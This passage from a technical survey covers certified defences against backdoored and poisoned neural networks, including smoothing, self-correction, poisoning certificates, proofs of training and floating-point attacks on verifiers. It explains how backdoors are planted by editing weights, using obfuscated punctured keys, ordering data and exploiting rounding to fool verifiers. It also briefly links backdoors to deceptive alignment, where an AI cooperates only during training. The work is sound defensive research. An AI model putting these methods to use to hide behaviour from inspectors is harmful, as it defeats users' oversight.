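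Jeremy Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into a certificate in 2019. Let p be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy of x the label A. If p is above one half, the majority label is A for every image within Euclidean distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The worst case for a given p is a network that answers A on one side of a flat boundary and something else on the other. For the noise to land on the A side with probability p, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. If x moves that far towards the boundary, the noise is centred on it and the vote is tied.

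The formula doesn't assume anything about the network, so it also holds for a backdoored one. The user has to estimate p by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the label A, then p is above 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 2.5σ.

That radius is small compared with many triggers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 3-by-3 white square on a black background has a Euclidean length of 3. To cover it, σ would have to be about 1.2, which is more than the whole brightness range, and few networks would recognise anything under that much noise. Choudhary and colleagues' trigger may change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 24/255, giving it a length of up to 5.2.

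Like any robustness certificate, this one doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. Smoothing can defeat a backdoor like the one in the bank example, which relies on small changes to an application. But *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that smoothing can't handle. A tax authority buys a network to screen tax returns for fraud, and the supplier has built in a secret list of favoured people. The supplier can corrupt the network's answers for every input close to a favoured person's return, with little effect on the network's average accuracy. The noisy copies of that return will then all agree on the wrong answer.

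### Immunising a network when it runs

Goldwasser and colleagues adapted smoothing to networks that may be malicious. Their version applies to a network h that outputs a number between −1 and 1 instead of a label. The user averages the outputs over noisy copies of the input, which gives a smoothed function h̃ with two guarantees:

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) ‖x − y‖

error of h̃ ≤ error of h + 2Lσ√d

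d is the number of values in each input, and the error is the average distance from the correct output. The first bound holds for any h, even one built maliciously, and for every pair of inputs. This is possible because h̃ outputs a number, which can change gradually, rather than a label, which can't. The second bound requires the correct output to change by at most L per unit of distance and the inputs to be uniformly distributed over some region.

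More noise improves the first bound but worsens the second. Suppose the task is to output 1 for one handwritten digit and −1 for another. Two such images are typically about 10 apart, so L is at least 0.2. With d = 784, the second bound then adds 11.2σ to the error. The error can't exceed 2, so this bound is useless once σ passes 0.18. With so little noise, the first bound allows a change of length 0.1 to move the output from −1 to 1. So for digits, the two bounds together guarantee nothing useful. However, the user can measure the accuracy of h̃ on test images instead of relying on the second bound, and the first bound still holds.

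The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the image, but it can be large. Estimating h̃(x) to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 runs, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 106,000.

The main weakness is that the defender has to know how large the trigger is. As with certified training, an attacker who knows the limit can exceed it. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that error-correcting codes would let their signature backdoor survive any noise well below the size of its trigger. The defender can raise σ, but the noise needed to stop the trigger may also ruin the network's answers on clean inputs.

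### Correcting a program that is sometimes wrong

Smoothing fails against the list of favoured people because it queries the network only near the given input, where the attacker knows to plant wrong answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues query the network away from that input and work out the answer from the results. The idea comes from 1980s research on programs that correct their own errors.

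Suppose a program P should add and subtract whole numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n. It gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, and nobody knows which. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks for

P(P(x + u) + P(y − u)).

For example, if n = 100, x = 27, y = 58 and u = 64, and P makes no mistake, the first inner call returns 91 and the second returns 94, which is −6 modulo 100. The outer call adds these to get 185, or 85 modulo 100, which equals 27 + 58.

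Each of the three calls fails about 15% of the time, so an attempt goes wrong at most about 45% of the time. The user repeats the calculation with a new u each time and takes the majority answer. After s attempts, the probability that wrong answers form a majority is at most about exp(−s/200), or 0.7% for 1,000 attempts. The user doesn't need to learn which inputs P gets wrong.

This works because the errors are scattered at random, but an attacker could instead make P fail on every sum that starts with 27. That corrupts only 1% of additions, yet the call for 27 + u then fails whatever u is. A defence therefore has to choose its queries so that each one, taken alone, is a random input from the whole range.

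### Where self-correction provably works

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues neutralise backdoors without finding them when the correct output is close to a linear function of the input and the inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex region. To find the output at an input x\*, the defender picks two points on a ray that starts at x\*, queries the network at both, and extends the straight line through the two outputs back to x\*. The defender samples the points so that each one, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the region. Even an attacker who knows x\* can't corrupt most of these queries without making the network wrong on a large part of the region, which an accuracy test would reveal. The defender repeats the procedure along other rays and takes the median of the results.

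This method can amplify small errors. In a 100-dimensional ball, nearly all the volume is close to the surface. If x\* is the centre, the two points might lie 98% and 99% of the way to the edge, and extending the line back to the centre can multiply the network's errors by 197. In general, the network has to be within δ/20n of the correct output on most inputs for the corrected output to be within δ on every input. The attacker can still choose where in that range the output falls. A refined version uses clean data to remove this bias, provided the noise in the data isn't malicious.

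For polynomials of degree k, the defender queries k + 1 points on each ray and fits a polynomial to the outputs. This can multiply the errors by about (80nk²)ᵏ, which is more than 10¹⁴ for n = 100 inputs and k = 3. Rapid growth seems hard to avoid, since Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a closely related task requires a factor that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k.

Both methods are local, meaning that they correct the output for one input at a time. A global method produces an entire clean model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have one for functions whose inputs are all 1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs, such as x₃x₇. Their method requires every weight in the correct function to be either zero or at least some τ in size, which is true of shallow decision trees and of 1-or-−1 functions that depend on only a few inputs. It has three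 steps:

1. Query the suspect network to find the products with large weights, using a method called the Goldreich–Levin algorithm.
2. Discard the network's own values for those weights and estimate them again from clean data.
3. Return the weighted sum as the new model.

A backdoor that flips the output on one input in a million changes each weight by at most two millionths, so it doesn't affect which products the first step finds. Every sufficiently accurate network leads to the same list, and the clean data determine the rest. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define security in the same way, requiring the result to be essentially the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivered. They need no assumption about the supplier, and the user can check the network's accuracy with a modest number of test examples.

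However, the theorem applies only to very accurate networks. If the correct function is a decision tree of depth 7 on 128 input variables, the network must make fewer than two mistakes per million inputs.

Typical networks fall outside these results for a more basic reason. Photographs aren't uniformly distributed over a convex region, and nobody knows a simple formula that the correct labels nearly follow. Self-correction needs some such structure, because if the correct answers at different inputs were unrelated, querying the network elsewhere would give no information about the correct answer at x\*. An older theorem by Vitaly Feldman also implies that, without assumptions about the data, querying a network can't in general be much more efficient than learning from random examples, so the user might just as well train a new model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether broader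 families of functions that occur in real data allow self-correction.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

The undetectable backdoors in the previous section fool an inspector who has only the model. A defender who waits until the network is in use also has the input, which may contain the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when this extra information is enough. They consider a class F of functions with two possible labels and define a game:

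1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F that gives x\* the other label but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender can read the function and draw more inputs from D, and must say which pair it is.

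When there are only two labels, detecting the trigger is equivalent to correcting the output, because the right label for a triggered input is the one the network didn't output.

The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could remove an odd case from f instead of adding one. Suppose F contains the functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who saw x\* before choosing f could let f output 1 on x\* and let f\* output 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 at a random place, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it was.

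This assumption also means that the results don't cover the sticker on a stop sign, because the attacker picks that pattern rather than drawing it at random from ordinary photographs. The game is closer to the tax authority's problem, if the supplier wants to favour one randomly selected person.

#### How well an unlimited defender can do

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the highest probability of winning that it can guarantee is

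max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)).

VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. Θ means "up to a constant factor". Rare triggers are *easier* to catch because the backdoored function is then almost always right, so the defender can learn the correct labels from its outputs.

The proof uses voting. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the label of the input being checked. At least four times out of five, the backdoor has altered none of these examples. A known learning method then predicts the original label with an error rate of at most about 5ε · VC(F). The defender repeats this with new examples and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's label. For a VC dimension of 10 and a backdoor that affects one input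 in 100,000, the defender loses only about 0.15% of the time.

Conversely, suppose there are as many inputs as the VC dimension, all equally likely, and the functions in F can label them in every possible way. Changing the label of one input then gives another function in F, which the defender has no reason to suspect. For neural networks, the VC dimension is at least roughly the number of weights, so a network with a million weights gets a useful guarantee only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a million.

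#### Defenders with limited time

The learning method in this proof takes exponential time. If an efficient learning algorithm exists for F, the defender can use it instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues show that the converse is false, using a somewhat artificial class of random functions.

Efficient defence is impossible for circuits in general if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, and obfuscates it. To add the backdoor, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one that works everywhere except at the trigger x\*, writes the wrong output for x\* into the program, and obfuscates the result. The defender has the program and the trigger but can barely do better than guessing, because the punctured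 key doesn't reveal the correct output at x\*. ReLU networks can compute any such circuit, so no efficient method can defend all of them.

Decision trees are much easier to defend when the inputs are uniformly random strings of zeros and ones. A tree checks one bit at each step until it reaches a leaf, which holds the label. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in the original tree and a leaf at depth k\* in the backdoored tree, and the two leaves hold different labels. The trees then disagree on every input that reaches those same two leaves, which is at least a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵏ\*⁾ of all inputs.

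If the backdoor affects at most 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs, about one in a trillion, the two depths must add up to at least 40, so at least one of the two leaves is at depth 20 or more. If the original tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches one that deep less than 0.1% of the time, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender can reject any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

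Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computed its answer. The approach is difficult to extend to other functions. For logical formulas, one could look for a gate (a single "and" or "or" step) that receives an unusual combination of inputs when the formula is given the trigger. But Christiano and colleagues give a backdoored formula in which every gate receives each combination at least an eighth of the time on random inputs, so no gate stands out. Rewriting the formula first might expose the backdoor.

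Backdoors are of interest partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate only when it recognises that it is being trained. In that case nobody picks the trigger at random, so the voting defence may fail, and a second model trained in a similar way might learn the same behaviour. However, the developers would have the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game doesn't. Such information can be decisive. In the circuit construction, for example, a defender with the original, unpunctured key could compute the correct output at x\* and recognise the trigger immediately.

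## What can be guaranteed about how a model was trained?

Some guarantees concern how a model was trained rather than its finished weights. If an outsider may have added poisoned examples to the data, an honest trainer can prove a limit on how much those examples changed the model. If the trainer may be the attacker, a customer can demand proof that the trainer ran the training it declared.

### What a poisoning certificate says

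Let L(D, x) be the label that input x gets from a model trained on dataset D. A poisoning certificate for x states that

for all D′ that differ from D by at most r examples, L(D′, x) = L(D, x).

D may itself be the poisoned dataset. If the attacker added at most r examples, the clean dataset is one of the D′, so the certified label is the one that clean training would have given. The input x may also contain the trigger. A certificate for a stop sign with a sticker on it then means that the poisoned model gives this sign the same label as a clean model would. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this stops a backdoor only if the trigger doesn't work on a model trained on clean data. It doesn't stop natural trojans, which clean models also have.

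This guarantee is much easier to specify than the absence of a trigger. The specifier must choose r and the training procedure, but not a class of triggers, target label, success rate or input distribution. The clean reference is the model that the same procedure would produce without the attacker's examples, so nobody has to define correct behaviour. An emergency flag is unlikely to cause a false alarm, because thousands of honest examples would teach the model to respond to it, and it would still respond if a few were removed. Choosing r is difficult because the defender rarely knows how many examples an attacker contributed.

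### Voting among models with separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains such certificates by voting. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts, based only on the example itself. The trainer fits a separate model to each part, and the ensemble returns the label with the most votes. Inserting or deleting one example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

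Suppose 50 models classify a sign, with 30 votes for "stop", 18 for "speed limit" and two for other labels. Each poisoned example can at worst turn a "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which narrows the gap by two. After five poisoned examples, "stop" still leads 25 to 23. After six, the vote is tied at 24, so the result stays "stop" only if the tie-breaking rule favours it.

Altering an example already in the data can change two votes, because it amounts to deleting the old version from one part and inserting the new one into another. A certificate for five insertions therefore covers only two alterations.

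The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The median certificate is the number of insertions or deletions at which the ensemble still provably classifies half of the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
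| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Using more models allows a larger gap in votes between the top two classes, but leaves each model less data to learn from. Digits are so simple that the combined vote of 3,000 poor models, each trained on 20 images, is still accurate. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 lowers both the accuracy and the certificate.

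Nine examples are less than 0.02% of the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. Khaddaj and colleagues added a red square to 1% of the same images, or 500 examples, which is far more than the guarantee covers. Certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn what images look like from the whole training set without its labels. With 1,000 models, the median certificate on CIFAR-10 was 392 changed labels, at an accuracy of 89.0%.

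*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by letting each example contribute to several models. Further improvements to the voting scheme may not add much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, then with a training set of N examples it can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If that is true, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided it uses the most data-efficient learner available. Larger certificates would then have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples.

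#### Votes on generated text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and changing one token can change all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore defines two properties: stability, which means that poisoning can't change the output, and validity, which means that poisoning can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often what a user cares about, since many wordings are harmless.

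Validity can be much easier to certify. Suppose 50 models vote on the next token, with 30 votes for A, 18 for B and two for a harmful token C. An attacker can make B win by moving seven votes from A to B. Making C win requires moving 16 votes, with some taken from both A and B. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm computes the number of votes an attacker must move to make a harmful token win.

Researchers have certified that an agent's tool calls, the commands it sends to other software, remain valid when up to 0.5% of the training data is changed. For a model trained on human preferences, they certified stability over eight tokens. The main obstacle is the computation needed to run a whole ensemble for each answer. Training only part of each model reduces this computation but weakens the guarantee.

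### Smoothing the training set

Partition aggregation gives a guarantee against arbitrary changes to a few examples. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) instead certifies against small changes, by applying randomised smoothing to the training data. It adds random noise to every training image, trains a model on the result, repeats this up to 1,000 times with new noise, and takes a vote among the models. The vote should not change if the attacker's patterns are small compared with the noise, as with votes over noisy copies of an input.

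The certificate limits the combined length of all the patterns in the training data, √(Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖²), where δᵢ is the pattern added to image i. The combined length is 0.32 for a pattern of length 0.1 on each of ten images, and 9.5 for a 3-by-3 white square on each of ten black backgrounds. By comparison, the noise in these experiments had a standard deviation of at most 0.5 per pixel.

Weber and colleagues used triggers of length 0.1, so a one-pixel trigger on a digit changed that pixel by a tenth of the brightness range. Of the triggered images that fooled an undefended model, RAB provably classified 23% to 25% correctly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 9% to 16% on ImageNette, where it used 200 models. Without requiring a proof, it classified 30% to 43% correctly. The models started from pretrained weights and learned from only 60 MNIST images or 50 CIFAR-10 images, 0.1% of each training set.

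Weber and colleagues define the reference dataset as the poisoned dataset with the trigger patterns removed, and it may still contain labels that the attacker changed. If it does, the certificate limits the effect of the trigger patterns but not that of the wrong labels.

### Following every possible training run

Voting and smoothing both require a special way of training, but bound propagation can certify an ordinary training run of a single model. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) replaces every number in the training data with an interval that contains all the values the attacker could choose, and carries these intervals through each prediction, gradient and weight update. The final weight intervals contain every model the attacker could have caused. If all of these models give an input the right label, the prediction is certified. The input can also be an interval, which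 covers an attacker who alters both the training data and the test image.

The intervals can grow very quickly. Suppose a model has one weight w, starting at 0, and learns from one example whose label y the attacker can set anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. Each training step replaces w with

w − 0.5(w − y).

Suppose a weight w starts at 0 and each training step moves it halfway towards a target y, which is known only to lie between 0.9 and 1.1. After ten steps, w lies between 0.90 and 1.10. Interval arithmetic gives bounds of [0.45, 0.55] after one step, [0.625, 0.875] after two and [−4.67, 6.67] after ten. These bounds are loose because the method pairs the largest w with the smallest gradient, even though the gradient depends on w. Lorenz and colleagues show that the subtraction in each update always widens the interval, so longer training gives looser bounds.

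FullCert's guarantees are very weak. For a model trained from scratch to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, it certified 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The attacker could alter every image, but could change each pixel by at most 0.0001, about a fortieth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, with changes of up to 0.001, the certified accuracy was 75%.

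*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) assumes the attacker can poison at most n examples in each batch, the group of examples used for one weight update. For each weight, the method adds up the n largest changes that poisoned examples could make to the gradient. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the trainer also has to cap each example's influence. The analysis usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. However, in the paper's comparison on MNIST with changed labels, the method never certified more than partition aggregation with 3,000 models.

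The method was more useful for fine-tuning. Sosnin and colleagues took a classifier of retinal scans and retrained its last layers to recognise an additional disease, with 3,000 scans of that disease in each batch of 6,000. About 600 of those scans would need wrong labels before the guaranteed accuracy fell to the original model's. The guarantee against backdoors was much weaker. If the attacker could also alter the test image, changes of 0.009 per pixel brought the guaranteed accuracy below 50%. The model was highly sensitive to such changes even without poisoning, so limiting the poisoning couldn't help much.

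#### Exact bounds

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) removes much of the looseness by solving exact optimisation problems at every training step. These problems treat the w in the gradient and the w that the step updates as the same variable, so in the one-weight example the method would keep the interval at its true width. It requires solving two optimisation problems per weight at each step, or 20,000 for a network with 10,000 weights. Computing an exact answer for the whole training run is harder still. It is at least as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᴾ, the same complexity class as the search for a patch that works on every input in a region.

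*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes an entire training run, and the tests that follow it, as a single mixed-integer program. This gave the first certificates for ordinary gradient training that are both sound and complete, but the models were linear and had 80 to 320 training examples. With 100 examples, the solver could prove the worst case within an hour for up to five changed labels. For up to about four, retraining on every possible combination of changed labels could also settle the question. Existing incomplete methods guaranteed an accuracy of 0% in all of these settings, so the exact method is also useful for measuring how loose their guarantees are.

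The same bounds also apply to privacy. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses them to calculate an upper limit on the effect of removing or replacing a person's record. Unlike LUCID, it does not require training a separate network for each record.

### Proving that the declared training took place

All of these certificates assume that the trainer followed the procedure. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) shows that a dishonest trainer can easily depart from it by editing a trained network's weights by hand. The attacker finds neurons that barely affect the network's accuracy, strengthens their response to the trigger, and connects them to the score of the target label. This takes only a few sample images and no access to the training data. On four image datasets, the triggers worked at least 96% of the time and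 accuracy fell by less than three percentage points.

Hong and colleagues argue that no defence can catch every such backdoor, because an attacker who knows the defence can adapt the edits to it. They compare the problem to finding malicious code in a compiled program. This argument is an analogy, not a theorem, but the cryptographic results that followed a year later support it. Since users can't screen arbitrary networks, Hong and colleagues suggest asking for a proof that the trainer trained the network correctly.

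#### Training transcripts

One way to prove how a model was trained is to let an auditor repeat some of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, 2023) describes a training transcript, which contains the data, the training code and a series of saved weights called checkpoints. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, runs the declared training on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Models also fit examples unusually well for a while after training on them, so the auditor can test with little computation whether a checkpoint follows training on particular data.

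Transcripts suit large models because the trainer only has to keep records, but the auditor has to see the data and the weights. An auditor who repeats only part of the training can also miss a small change. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and the auditor repeats 50 at random, tampering with one segment goes undetected 95% of the time. Different chips also round numbers differently, so the auditor has to accept small differences in the weights, and an attacker may be able to hide small edits within that tolerance.

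#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a customer that a computation was correct without revealing the private values in it. The trainer publishes commitments to the dataset and the final weights, which are short codes that fix these values without disclosing them. The trainer then translates the training into a long list of equations and proves that the committed values satisfy them all. The customer can check the proof quickly, without repeating the training.

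Producing the proof takes the most computation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as much harder to prove than a single prediction, because training is long and often randomised, and each step depends on the last. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that most early work dealt with simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees, and that some systems reduce the computation by proving only a random sample of the training steps.

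Kaizen (Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) proves every step of a deep network's training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million parameters in Kaizen's version. Kaizen's steps used 16 images each, so a single pass over CIFAR-10 would take 3,125 steps and about 33 days of proving, and ordinary training makes many passes. The method is far too slow for large language models.

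Liang and colleagues avoid that computation by having the trainer prove a finished language model's test score instead. The trainer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer can't adapt the model to the test. Proving the network's main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

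Although the system's name refers to proof of training, the proof doesn't cover how the trainer obtained the weights. The method is a trustworthy way to test a secret model, but like any other test, it can miss behavior that appears only on untested inputs. A model with a handcrafted backdoor would pass if the auditor's texts didn't contain the trigger.

### What a proof of training doesn't rule out

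A model trained honestly on poisoned data will have a backdoor, and the proof of its training will still be valid. If the dataset contains images of stop signs with stickers, labeled "speed limit", the proof shows that the model was trained on those images. In Hong and colleagues' scenario, the customer supplies the training data, so a proof would rule out edits to the weights and leave only the risk that the customer's own data are poisoned. Partition aggregation could then limit that risk if the trainer also proved that each of the 50 models had learned only from its own part of the data.

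Someone who downloads a finished model has no such control. The supplier chose the data and may have poisoned any number of examples, so no realistic r is large enough. Reese and colleagues recommend checking where models come from, but consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses. A commitment to the dataset can still help if a backdoor is discovered later, because investigators can demand the data and confirm that it is the data used in training.

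The declared procedure can also be malicious. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted backdoors by changing the code that computes the training loss. A proof that this code ran as declared would still be valid, so somebody has to read the code as well.

Training also depends on random numbers, which are easier to overlook. They set the initial weights and the order of the examples. In Goldwasser and colleagues' random-features backdoor, the attacker tampers only with the random vectors and then trains the last layer honestly. A proof that every later step was correct doesn't detect this attack if the trainer is free to choose the starting values. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker can also plant a backdoor just by choosing the order of clean training examples.

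Poisoning certificates have a related weakness. Levine and Feizi's method requires each model's training to be fully deterministic, and the exact certificates from 2026 hold for only one set of initial weights and one order of the training data. Both kinds of certificate guarantee that poisoned examples would not have changed the prediction under those random choices, but they don't rule out that someone made the choices maliciously.

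The trainer should generate all the random numbers from a short seed by a public method, and the proof should cover this step. That prevents the trainer from writing a hidden pattern directly into the starting weights. But a trainer who can pick the seed could still train 1,000 models and deliver the one with the most convenient weakness. Deriving the seed from the dataset doesn't fully solve this, since the trainer could get a new seed by changing one harmless example.

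It's safer for the customer to supply the seed after the trainer has committed to the data and the code. If neither side trusts the other, the trainer can commit to a secret number before the customer sends a second one, and they can use the sum as the seed. Neither side can then control the seed, provided the customer doesn't let the trainer start again when it doesn't like the result. For the same reason, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's protocol includes a method of committing to the seed.

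If the data is trusted, the code inspected and the randomness verified, a proof of training would establish that honest training produced the model, and so that it has no backdoor under the definition by process. The model could still have working triggers. Tao and colleagues found natural trojans in 56 ordinary models, all of which could have come with valid proofs.

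## Does a proof about the network hold for the deployed system?

Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation, and the rounding errors depend on the number format and the order of the additions. These errors are usually tiny, but an attacker who chooses the weights can make the output depend on them, so that a network that is harmless in exact arithmetic behaves maliciously when deployed.

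### Two sums

Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits: 24 in single precision and 53 in double precision. Single precision can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but just above that it can represent only the even ones. Szász and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

In single precision, the computer rounds 16,777,217 back to 16,777,216, so the answer is 0. In double precision the answer is 1.

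Double precision has the same problem with larger numbers. Calculated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and calculate them in parallel, so the order of addition can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once, and it can vary from run to run. Each neuron computes such a sum, using weights that the supplier chose.

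### When the solver makes the error

Verifiers also round numbers, and the resulting errors can hide a backdoor. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) tested MIPVerify, which relies on a general-purpose optimisation solver. They added a backdoor to an MNIST classifier, triggered by a slightly brighter top-left pixel. The trigger was well within the distance that MIPVerify checked, so the correct result was that 100% of test images had an adversarial example. Because of rounding errors in the solver, MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same figure as for the network without the backdoor. Three different solvers made the same mistake in tests on a smaller network.

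The simplest version of the attack used weights of around 10¹⁷, which the team calls "painfully obvious to spot". A disguised version without extreme weights worked almost as reliably, so looking for huge weights will catch only attackers who don't disguise them.

Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence, changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The backdoor relied on large numbers cancelling exactly. With the noise, it stopped working for good about half the time and became detectable by the verifier the other half. Accuracy stayed at 98.11%. In a noisy copy whose backdoor still worked, MIPVerify found it for 98.3% of the test images. The user should deploy the noisy copy, because that is the network the verifier checked.

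Zombori and colleagues used double precision; this amount of noise would have no effect on a network stored in single precision, where rounding removes a change of one part in a billion. They expect other numerical attacks to be possible, so the defence counters this attack but may not stop others.

### When the proof is right but the running network differs

Exact arithmetic in the verifier would have prevented MIPVerify's mistake, but it can't help if the deployed network itself rounds numbers. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They searched for inputs at almost exactly distance ε from a decision boundary and found adversarial examples for networks that two verifiers had declared robust.

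Those examples rely on a very small difference between the ideal network and the running one. Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker can make the difference as large as they like. They built MNIST classifiers whose behaviour depends on the computing environment instead of the image. One was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% accurate in single precision, and another was the reverse. The behaviour of three more depended on the order of additions. On one graphics processor, one of these was 0.11% accurate when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% accurate in batches of ten. Trigger inversion would not find this kind of backdoor, because the trigger isn't in the input.

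The team ran eight verifiers in a total of ten configurations on these networks.

| What activates the backdoor | Environments in which it appeared | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest case | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder case | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest case | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

In most of these failures, the verifier's result held for the ideal network but not for the running one. The last row is disputable because the backdoor never appeared in any environment the team tried. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because nobody can list every order of operations that a complex system might use. They also attribute the four successes in the harder case to luck, since none of the methods guarantees that its bounds cover every order.

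### Honest weights and hostile weights

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measures how much rounding matters in ordinary networks. It tests a formally verified robustness certifier that computes with exact fractions. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the margin between two labels can change per unit of distance. If the margin at x is greater than Lε for every competing label, no input within ε of x can get a different label. L is usually larger than necessary, which could leave enough room for rounding errors.

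A proof about the network doesn't always hold for the deployed system. Murray found false certificates for three ordinarily trained image classifiers, but only for distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances people normally certify, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates.

Murray then edited the networks to make their rounding errors about a million times larger while hardly changing their ideal behaviour. The edited MNIST network was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and for 24 of those Murray found a nearby image that the running network labelled differently. On CIFAR-10 the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

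Rounding is therefore a minor concern for someone who trained the network honestly, but not for someone who suspects the supplier. Pham and Sun trained the networks in their experiments themselves, so rounding is unlikely to undermine those results, but that may not hold for someone who applies their method to a stranger's network.

### Proofs that include rounding

A verifier can allow for rounding by putting a limit on it. According to a standard result in numerical analysis, adding n numbers in any order gives an error of at most about

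(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the limit is about 2 × 2⁻²⁴ × 2²⁵ = 4. The exact answer is 1, so every order gives a result between −3 and 5. This range includes both 0 and 1, and it also covers double precision, whose errors are smaller. A verifier that used it would probably answer "unknown" for a network that depended on such a sum.

Murray's new certifier applies the same idea to whole networks. It requires the margin to exceed Lε + D, where D bounds the effect of rounding at every input within ε of x. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but separate Python code issues the certificates, and nobody has formally verified that code. The certifier rejects every certificate that the counterexamples refuted, and it certifies nothing for the deliberately edited networks.

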